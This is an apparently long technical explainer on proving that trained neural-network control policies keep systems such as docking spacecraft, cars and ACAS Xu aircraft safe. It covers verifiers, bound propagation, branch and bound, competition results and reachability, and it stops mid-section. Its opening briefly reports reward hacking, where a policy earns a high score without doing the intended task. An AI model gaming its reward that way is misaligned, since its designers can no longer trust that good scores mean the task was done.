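# Verifying neural network control policies after training, and the cost of redesign when they fail

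## What it means to verify a trained control policy

To verify a neural network control policy after training is to prove mathematically that the finished network will keep a physical system within a stated requirement from every starting condition the requirement covers. The policy, or controller, is the trained network, which maps the observed state of the system, such as its position and speed, to an action, such as a thrust or a steering angle. Engineers mostly obtain such policies through reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm runs the network in a simulator, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network to raise the score. In imitation learning, the algorithm fits the network to decisions made by a human or an older controller. The resulting policies can be good enough for hardware in orbit. According to Tech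 Briefs' *Motion in Space*, a Naval Research Laboratory team used reinforcement learning to train Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, to dock in microgravity without human intervention.

Neither kind of training comes with a guarantee. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended, and to overfitting, in which a policy matches its demonstrations but generalizes poorly. A reward penalty also discourages forbidden behavior without ruling it out. In the spacecraft docking environment of *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), going too fast reduces the reward, but so does running out of time, so a policy that sometimes speeds can still score well. Anyone who wants to fly that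 policy has to show that it never speeds.

### What simulation leaves open

Simulating the policy many times is a natural first step in looking for failures, but it can test only a finite number of the infinitely many starting states, since positions and speeds vary continuously. If 1,000 runs from random starts all end well, we can exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%, and only for starts drawn in the same way. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes another difficulty, specific to control: a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so small errors can build up and a failure may appear only late in a long run.

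In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe a policy for a simulated car that behaved safely in all 1,000 sampled runs. Their verifier still could not certify it and flagged a possible violation after only three time steps. The sampled runs almost never entered several of the flagged regions. Either the simulations missed a rare failure or the verifier's approximations were too coarse, and Kresse and colleagues do not determine which.

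Simulation is much better at showing that a policy is bad than at showing that it is good. A single run that breaks the requirement is enough to refute the policy, unless the simulator's rounding and integration errors caused the apparent violation. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, begins by simulating random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA therefore recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a violation (Sasaki, Wooding et al., *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

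### The formal question

A proof needs a mathematical model of whatever the policy steers. Control engineers call that thing the plant, be it a car, a pendulum or a spacecraft, and describe it by equations of motion. Policy and plant acting on each other make up the closed loop: the policy receives the state and issues an action, the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. In most designs the policy acts at fixed intervals and its action stays constant in between. One turn of the loop is then

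x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy and f is the plant model.

The closed-loop system being verified includes the controller's timing as well as the network. ARCH-COMP, the yearly friendly competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on, includes a controller for an inverted pendulum that issues a new torque every 0.05 seconds. Three tools verified it in 2026. A fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same network and pendulum because it analyzed a different closed loop, in which the network's output changes continuously instead of in steps.

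The specification is the precise requirement to be proved. For a simple safety requirement, it consists of a set X0 of starting states, a set U of unsafe states and a time span of T steps. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, must determine whether every trajectory that starts in X0 stays outside U at every step from 0 to T. Some specifications set T to a few seconds' worth of steps, while others require safety forever. A verifier can check a finite span step by step, but an endless one requires an argument that covers all future steps, for instance that the set of states the loop can enter has stopped growing.

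A real plant keeps moving between steps, so a formula that covers only the states at each step would miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps. To catch these violations, Kresse and colleagues compute, for each step, a "tube" that contains every state the system can pass through before the next action, and they require that no part of the tube overlap U.

### A spacecraft docking in two dimensions

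In a small problem that recurs at almost every stage of this work, a "deputy" spacecraft has to approach a passive "chief" and dock with it, with both moving in a plane. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in full. The chief sits at the origin, and the deputy is described by its x and y position and its velocity along each axis. The policy receives these four numbers and returns two thrust forces, one per axis.

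The plant model is the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of the relative motion of two spacecraft orbiting close together. Most of the acceleration is thrust divided by the deputy's mass, 12 kg. The rest comes from two weak orbital effects, a push away from the chief's orbit that grows with the deputy's offset from it and a sideways deflection that grows with the deputy's speed. Both depend on the mean motion n, the orbit's angular rate, which is 0.001027 radians per second (one orbit in about 102 minutes).

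The safety requirement is a speed limit that tightens as the deputy approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. At 100 m the limit is 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 100, or about 0.41 m/s. At the chief it is 0.2 m/s, the highest speed at which docking is allowed. Each metre of approach takes about 2 mm/s off the limit, so a deputy that flies straight in as fast as the rule permits must brake all the way. From 100 m, that fastest legal approach takes about 340 seconds to come within half a metre.

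*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses docking as a test because earlier work had posed it as a challenge problem, it naturally has more than one kind of requirement, and existing methods had failed to verify those requirements. Docking is still a modest problem. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of a US research effort that worked on docking, describes the docking verification as state of the art, but also as a sign that the methods are limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

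"Docking" refers to several different specifications, and a result for one does not carry over to another. In ARCH-COMP, the deputy starts between 70 and 106 m from the chief along each axis, moving at up to 0.28 m/s in either direction on each, and must respect the speed limit for 40 seconds. The fastest approach the limit allows takes roughly eight times that long, so a proof would not cover the docking itself. Mandal and colleagues analysed positions within 25 m along each axis. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the plant and the one-second step but uses a network only to correct the output of a conventional linear controller.

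The requirement may also have to change to suit the verifier. The speed limit contains square roots, which the tools of Mandal and colleagues could not handle, so they replaced it with a condition built from straight-line pieces in 400 directions. The geometry of that construction implies that the substitute differs from the true limit at 100 m by at most about 0.02 mm/s. They enlarged the unsafe set slightly and shrank the docking region from a circle of radius 0.5 m to a square that fits inside it. Both changes make the task harder, so a proof for the altered requirement also holds for the original.

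### What a specification can demand

Some properties concern a single decision. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The policy must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a small error of that situation. A verifier can check this by examining the network alone, without a plant model, and a separate yearly contest, VNN-COMP, compares tools on such problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes these checks from those whose specification refers to the states of a plant, which ARCH-COMP covers.

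A trajectory property concerns what the closed loop does over time, and a policy can violate it even when each decision is good on its own. In docking, for example, a verifier might prove that the policy always thrusts towards the chief, but thrusting that way at every step could build up more speed than the limit allows. A violation can also become unavoidable many steps before it occurs. Kresse and colleagues mention a car approaching an obstacle too fast for its brakes. The car has hit nothing yet and its present state is safe, but no available action will prevent the collision.

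Trajectory properties include safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that the system never enters a bad state, as with the speed limit. A liveness property requires that it eventually enters a good one, as with reaching the docking region. Under the definitions Mandal and colleagues use, a finite trajectory that ends in a bad state refutes a safety property, but refuting a liveness property requires an infinite trajectory with no good state. A deputy that has not docked after an hour might still dock in the next minute. Many specifications avoid this problem by adding a deadline. In ARCH-COMP, for example, a wheeled robot has to reach its goal region within 10 seconds.

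Safety alone can be easy to achieve. A deputy that sits at rest on the chief's orbit, some way behind it, and never fires its thrusters will never break the speed limit, but it will also never dock. The full docking task is therefore a reach-while-avoid problem, meaning that every trajectory from X0 must enter the goal region and never enter U.

Stability requires the system to settle at an equilibrium, or in a small region around it, and remain there. A deputy that drifted through the docking region and out again would satisfy the liveness property as written but would not be stable. For a hovering quadrotor or a pole balanced on a cart, stability is the main property one wants to verify.

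### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it has proved the property for every initial state in X0. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, a concrete state or trajectory on which the policy violates the specification. "Unknown" means it has done neither.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Researchers treat soundness as almost non-negotiable, and the scoring of VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, reflects this. Under the rules described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, gets nothing for an unknown result or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

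For networks built from piecewise-linear units, the common kind, verifying even a single decision is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. A complete verifier with a time limit therefore still returns some unknowns. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used one to check how image networks respond to altered inputs, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. The verifier timed out in 1% of cases for a network that reads handwritten digits and 5% for TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing network. For closed loops, Kresse and colleagues recall that the exact reachable set (all the states that the loop can enter from X0) is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning that no algorithm can compute it in every case.

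Most closed-loop verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If this set doesn't overlap U, neither does the reachable set, so the verdict is sound. If it does overlap U, the overlap may include a real violation or may consist entirely of states that the system never enters. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes the second case as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) points out that this looseness compounds in a closed loop, because loose bounds on one action widen the set of possible next states, which in turn loosens the bounds on the next action.

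A controller can be safe even when a tool reports "unknown". In the 2026 ARCH-COMP, two of the four tools reported a result for docking, and both results were "unknown", CORA's after 95 seconds and JuliaReach's after 7. Sasaki and colleagues note that simulations suggested the controller was correct. They attribute the difficulty of verifying it to the curved speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the set.

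The starting set probably also makes verification harder. Its worst corner is 99 m from the chief, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s. That leaves a margin of about 7 mm/s for all of the tool's approximations combined. The JuliaReach team completed the proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which widens the margin to about 0.2 m/s.

That smaller proof is a full certificate, meaning a verified verdict together with the model, specification and assumptions under which it holds. It covers one network and one set of equations, for the slower starts, over 40 seconds. It does not establish whether the policy meets the specification from the faster starts.

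### The order of the work

Because an unknown or falsified verdict is common at the first attempt, verification after training is seldom a single run. The work goes in this order:

1. State what is to be proved: the plant model, the starting states, the unsafe or goal states and the time span.
2. Verify, by running a tool on the network, or on the network and the plant model together.
3. Diagnose any verdict other than "verified". The fault may lie in the policy, in a specification that no policy could meet, or in the looseness of the analysis.
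4. Change whatever the diagnosis points to. If that is the policy, the engineers can train it again, redesign it or patch it only where it fails.
5. Verify again, and on the whole specification, since a new policy may fail where the old one passed.
6. Accept the result, or decline to, after judging whether the model and the assumptions match the real system closely enough.

Mandal and colleagues also went through this loop with docking, where they found counterexamples in the first network they analysed and redesigned it. Teams can't easily predict how many times they will have to repeat the loop because, according to *Verification in the Loop* (2021), adjusting the training settings often affects the resulting network's properties unpredictably.

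Verification is left until after training mainly because it takes a lot of computation, according to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025). One alternative, which *Verification in the Loop* calls "design-while-verify", runs the verifier during training and uses its output to steer the policy towards one that can be verified. Other methods restrict the controller's structure so that the guarantee holds by construction. Verifying after training lets designers train the network however they like, but they don't know whether the policy can be certified until they have the verifier's result.

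## Checking the network by itself

To check a single decision, a verifier needs only the network, an input region X containing the situations of interest, and a region Y of forbidden outputs. It searches for an input in X that the network maps into Y, or for a proof that none exists.

In the obstacle-ahead example of Marzari and colleagues, the policy receives lidar distances and information about the goal, and returns three scores: y0 for going forward, y1 for turning left and y2 for turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. X is a box around the readings for an obstacle straight ahead, in which each reading may be off by up to some small ε. Y contains the outputs for which forward wins or ties:

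y0 ≥ y1 and y0 ≥ y2

Such a condition is easy to write backwards. The survey defines Y as the unsafe outputs but gives max(y1, y2) > y0, which describes the safe ones. A verifier given this condition would report a violation as soon as it found an input for which the robot turns away from the obstacle.

A verifier can search X directly for an input that causes a violation, or it can over-approximate the set of outputs the network can produce from X and compare the result with Y. If the over-approximation lies entirely inside Y, every input in X causes a violation. If it only partly overlaps Y, the verifier has to tighten it.

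### Exact search

Most of the networks that people verify consist of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the results to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

A network with one input and two such units is enough to show how the methods differ:

u = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x)

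Suppose x may lie anywhere in [−1, 1] and the property is u ≤ 1.5. On this range x+1 is never negative, so ReLU(x+1) equals x+1 and only ReLU(x) needs two cases. If x ≥ 0, it is active and u = (x+1) − x = 1. If x ≤ 0, it is inactive and u = x+1, which is at most 1. The maximum of u is therefore 1, so the property holds.

The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Once we choose a case for every unit, the output is a linear function of the input. The search for an input that leads from X to Y then becomes a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that standard algorithms solve quickly. The difficulty is that a network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

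Mixed-integer programming leaves the choice of cases to an optimization solver. Suppose z is known to lie between L and H, with L < 0 < H. The solver represents the unit's output y and its case d, which must be 0 or 1, by four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ H·d, y ≤ z − L·(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. The solver can also first let d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an approximation of the unit that takes little computation, and then require d to be 0 or 1 only where the approximation is too loose.

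Another approach uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an SMT solver for ReLU networks by extending the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Their solver gives each unit two variables, one for z and one for the output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs to that unit. It also tightens the bounds on all variables as it runs, and a unit whose bounds show that z is always positive or always negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to settle the rest.

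### Interval bounds

Enclosing the outputs is much cheaper than searching through cases. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range through the network one operation at a time. For the example network on [−1, 1]:

- x+1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x+1) lies in [0, 2].
- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- u therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the proof fails. The output could reach 2 only if ReLU(x+1) were 2, which requires x = 1, and ReLU(x) were 0, which requires x ≤ 0. Intervals bound each value separately, so they don't capture that both depend on the same x.

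Cutting the input range into pieces limits this error:

| Piece of the input range | ReLU(x+1) | ReLU(x) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 0.5] | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| [0.5, 1] | [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |

The bound on u is at most 1.5 on every piece, and the pieces cover [−1, 1], so the property holds. The proof leaves no margin, however. On any piece of width w to the right of zero, the interval bound is 1 + w, although u is exactly 1 there. Proving u ≤ 1.01 would take 100 such pieces, and no finite number of them would prove u ≤ 1, which is also true. Properties that hold by a small margin therefore take a lot of computation to prove this way.

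### Linear bounds with an adjustable slope

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared input. Instead of a range, it gives each unit a straight line that lies above its output and another that lies below. For a unit whose z stays on one side of zero, both lines coincide with the unit's actual behavior and nothing is lost. For an unstable unit, one whose z can take either sign between L and H, the lines are

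α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ H·(z − L)/(H − L)

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others.

To bound the output from above, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each unit that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. In the example ReLU(x+1) is simply x+1. ReLU(x) enters with a minus sign, so its lower line αx applies:

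u ≤ (x+1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x

The right-hand side is largest on [−1, 1] at x = 1, where it equals 2 − α. A slope of α = 1 gives u ≤ 1, which is the exact maximum, so the property follows without any cutting. A slope of 0 gives only u ≤ 2, which is no better than the interval bound. Any slope of at least 0.5 is enough to prove u ≤ 1.5.

The lower bound on u uses the upper line of ReLU(x), which is (x+1)/2 on [−1, 1]. This gives u ≥ (x+1) − (x+1)/2 = (x+1)/2 ≥ 0. The linear method therefore gives the exact output range, [0, 1], while the interval method gave [−1, 2].

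Slope 0 is sometimes better than slope 1. For −ReLU(x) on the same range, slope 0 gives the exact upper bound of 0, while slope 1 gives only 1. The best slope for a unit depends on what the rest of the network does with its output, so choosing slopes by hand is impractical in a large network. The α-CROWN method instead adjusts them by gradient ascent, a step-by-step process like the one used to train networks, to make the bound tighter. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still correct if the adjustment stops early, though it may be looser.

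In a deeper network, the backward pass repeats layer by layer until only the input remains. It also needs L and H for every hidden unit. The simple method that gives the tightest values is to run the same procedure on each hidden unit as if it were the output. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say that one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. They also give lines for sines, products and other operations, so the method is not limited to ReLU networks.

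### Branch and bound

When the bounds for the whole problem are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem, bounds each part and splits again any part that remains undecided. The three-piece table above is a small example that splits the input range.

Input splitting suits control policies because many of them have few inputs. Halving every side of a box produces 16 pieces for the four inputs of the docking policy but 2^3072 for a small color image with 3,072 inputs. A verifier can also halve one side at a time. Li and colleagues describe one rule for choosing it, which multiplies each side's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and picks the side with the largest product, because cutting there should bring the greatest improvement.

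Some properties require splitting the input box even when the bounds are exact. The obstacle property holds if, for every input in X, left or right scores higher than forward. Left may do so only when the obstacle is slightly to the right, and right only when it is slightly to the left. Neither y1 − y0 nor y2 − y0 is then positive over the whole box, so no bound on either difference can prove the property. After the verifier splits the box, a single turn can score higher than forward throughout each piece.

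The other option is to split on a unit, creating one subproblem where its z is at least 0 and one where it is negative, so that the unit is linear in each. A network has finitely many units, so the splitting must end. This gives a complete verifier if the bounds take the split conditions into account, which ordinary linear bound propagation doesn't do. In the example, the subproblem x < 0 makes ReLU(x) equal to 0, so u = x+1. Maximizing x+1 over the original range [−1, 1], without the condition x < 0, gives 2 again.

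Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding the condition to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. When x is negative, −βx is positive or zero, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

u ≤ (x+1) − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x

With β = 1 the bound is 1, even though the maximization still runs over all of [−1, 1]. In this example one could instead shrink the input range to [−1, 0]. For a unit deep inside a network, the inputs that satisfy the condition usually don't form a box, so the multiplier is the practical way to use the condition. Earlier verifiers passed each subproblem to a linear programming solver, which handles such conditions but runs poorly on graphics processors. On a standard set of image-classification problems, Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with those solvers.

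The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the slopes and the multipliers. Li and colleagues describe its usual procedure for control problems. It first searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs in X and moving each one to bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once for the whole of X. If these bounds are inconclusive, it splits X into pieces and bounds tens of thousands of them at a time on a graphics processor, while continuing to search them for counterexamples.

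### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input in X that leads to Y is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed solution is easy to check by running the network once, but a method that solved every instance quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit evaluates the clause:

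y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If any of the three parts is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. If all are false, y is 0. The y values for m clauses add up to m exactly when every clause is true, so a verifier that can decide whether the output reaches m can solve the puzzle.

One gap remains, because X is a box and a variable could take a value such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues give a formula to exclude such values, but it does not exclude 0.5. This is easy to fix, so the theorem still holds. The property can require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each variable x. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

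The hardness proof limits what a complete verifier can achieve in the worst case, but it does not imply that a particular network is hard to verify, or that large networks are harder than small ones. In VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, using essentially the same construction as the proof, and four tools solved all of them.

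The bound of 2^n cases is also far too pessimistic for a network with few inputs. A single hidden layer of 100 ReLU units that reads four numbers, as the docking policy does, has about 10^30 conceivable combinations of active and inactive units. But each unit switches along a flat boundary, and 100 such boundaries divide four-dimensional space into at most 4.1 million regions, each with a single combination. More layers raise the count, but a small X lowers it because most units then stay on one side of their boundary.

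In robustness tests, Katz and colleagues proved that small changes to an aircraft-control network's input would not change its advice. For one test input, the proof time rose from 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied another set of problems for VNN-COMP 2026, rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing its outputs, which makes the same property harder to prove. Engineers can't tell from a network's size or accuracy how long verification will take, so in practice they find out by running the verifier.

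### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

The networks in those robustness tests came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which reduced the storage to less than 3 MB. Testers had put earlier versions of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient to prove the networks free of faults.

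Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It selects which network to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

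Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving the new networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting a problem into cases, but otherwise ran out of time. Reluplex solved all eight, each in under two minutes.

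The researchers then tested ten properties that mattered for the application. Seven of them show the range of results:

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
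| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out for 1 network | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

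The longest single proof, for property 6, took 50 hours and about 548,000 splits, a tiny fraction of 2^300. No branch of the search went more than 50 splits deep.

Of the two violated properties, only property 8 led to a plan to retrain the network. Its counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, a kind of discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The 35 violations of property 2 led to no change. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers concluded that this behavior was acceptable, which means the property had been too strict.

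### The tools in 2026

ACAS Xu became a standard test, and verifiers have since largely solved it. VNN-COMP 2026 posed 186 queries from the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all of them, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. They verified 139 queries and falsified 47. The first 45 queries in the list of run times were all verified, and are evidently property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to verify that property on the 41 networks it could handle. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, needed less than three seconds for each of the 45, not counting start-up. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

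The contest also shows how much verification depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds with adjusted slopes, and stops without splitting. It settled 92 of the 186 queries. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, so the other 85 needed more than a single round of those bounds.

α,β-CROWN took first place in the main track, settling 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 queries, which were divided into 24 groups. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The leading tools are well ahead of the others on some control problems. One group has 80 queries about the stability of a simulated quadrotor, and the network under test also contains a learned model of the quadrotor's motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80, and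 no other tool settled more than nine.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in image recognition. For a new group of 60 queries on image classifiers, the organizers deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the best tool in the contest settled 38. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 queries on a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone was not the obstacle, though some of those queries let only a single pixel vary. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample.

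Verifying a single decision often takes seconds for a policy with a handful of inputs and a few hundred units. However, verifying many single decisions does not by itself prove that the system is safe.

### Why safe decisions do not add up

The small example network shows what goes wrong. Suppose that x is a vehicle's position in metres and u its speed in metres per second, that the policy chooses a new speed every half second, and that there is a wall at x = 2. The vehicle then moves according to

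x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5·u(t)

The methods above prove that every speed the policy can output satisfies u ≤ 1.5. Starting from x = 0, the policy outputs a speed of 1 at each step. The vehicle moves to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and hits the wall after two seconds without exceeding its speed limit.

Between the second and third steps, the vehicle also leaves [−1, 1], the only region the proof covered. Extending the proof would not help, because u never exceeds 1 for any x. The collision results from the sum of the speeds, and the limit applies only to each speed separately.

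A stricter property might forbid any positive speed within some distance of the wall. The right distance depends on how far the vehicle travels before the next decision and, for a heavier vehicle, also on how quickly it can brake. That information is in the plant model, which a verifier of a single decision does not use.

The obstacle property has a similar gap. A robot that satisfies it will turn when the obstacle is straight ahead. After a small left turn, the obstacle is slightly to the right and the readings are outside X, so the property no longer applies and the robot may drive forward and clip the obstacle. The robot might also turn right again, bring the obstacle back to the center, and alternate between left and right indefinitely. It would then never reach its goal, even though every turn satisfies the property.

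For ACAS Xu, properties 3 and 4 guarantee that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn the networks advise instead will avoid a collision. The advice also affects which of the 45 networks the system consults next, so even a short encounter can involve several of them. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that an aircraft following the advice stays clear of others.

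X may also contain inputs that the system never receives, such as a combination of lidar readings that no real obstacle could produce. A counterexample at one of those inputs refutes the property as written, but the vehicle may still be safe. To find out which states occur, a verifier has to start from the set of initial states and repeatedly apply the policy and the plant model to compute the set of states at each next step.

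## Checking the policy and the system together over a limited time

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the closed loop at once. Let R(t) be the set of states the system can actually occupy at step t, and E(t) the set that the verifier computes to enclose it. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set E(0) equal to the starting set X0.
2. Enclose all the actions that the policy can output for states in E(t), using interval or linear bounds on the network.
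3. Push E(t) and these actions through the plant model, and enclose the result in a new set, E(t+1).
4. Test E(t+1) against the unsafe set U, and continue with the next step until t reaches T.

If none of the sets E(0) to E(T) overlaps U, the system is safe for T steps. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves this by showing by induction that each E(t) contains R(t). E(0) contains R(0) because the two are equal. If E(t) contains R(t), then E(t+1) contains R(t+1), because E(t+1) contains every successor of a state in E(t) and R(t+1) is the set of successors of states in R(t). The proof holds however loosely each E(t) fits R(t).

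For a goal region, E(t) has to lie entirely inside the region at some step, because a partial overlap would not prove that every trajectory gets there.

The algorithm finds the collision that no check of single decisions could reveal, in which the vehicle keeps to its speed limit and still hits a wall at x = 2. For starting positions in [0, 0.1], the policy always outputs a speed of 1, so each half-second step adds 0.5 to the position. The sets of possible positions after each of the four steps are [0.5, 0.6], [1, 1.1], [1.5, 1.6] and [2, 2.1]. The last set lies entirely at or beyond the wall, so every trajectory crashes.

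### How errors build up

The enclosures in that example are exact. In general they are not, and each step starts from the error that the steps before it left behind. Suppose a system with a single state x follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·π(x(t))

and the policy is π(x) = x, which a network can compute exactly as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The starting set is [−1, 1] and the requirement is |x| ≤ 2. Every state halves at each step, so the system is clearly safe.

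Now let a verifier bound the policy and the plant separately. Over [−1, 1] the policy's actions u fill exactly [−1, 1]. The plant calculation then takes x from one interval and u from the other, and the largest value of x − 0.5u is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Each later step multiplies the set by 1.5 again:

| Step | True set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
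| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| 3 | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−3.375, 3.375] |

At step 2 the computed set exceeds the limit of 2, so the verdict is "unknown". A better network verifier would not help, because the bounds on the policy were exact at every step. The error comes from combining x = 1 with the action −1, which the policy outputs only at x = −1. After ten steps the computed set is about 59,000 times as wide as the true one.

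### Keeping the dependence on the state

The verifier can avoid this problem by carrying a formula through the loop instead of a range. If the starting state is a, which can be any number in [−1, 1], then the action is also a, the next state is a − 0.5a = 0.5a, and the state after that is 0.25a. The verifier computes a range only when it compares the state with the limit, and those ranges are exact.

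A trained policy is rarely this simple, but linear bounds let the verifier treat it almost as if it were. If the verifier can show that π(x) always lies within 0.1 of x, it writes the action as x + 0.1b, where b is a new unknown in [−1, 1] that represents the approximation error. The next state is 0.5a − 0.05b, which lies within 0.55 of zero. The bound falls to 0.325 at the following step, then to about 0.21, and approaches 0.1. Each step now shrinks the errors from earlier steps, whereas before it magnified them.

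Li and colleagues obtain this effect within one step by treating the policy and the plant as a single computation, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and applying linear bound propagation to all of it. The output is a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. A box is enough for a system with one state variable, but with two or more it loses the relations between coordinates from one step to the next.

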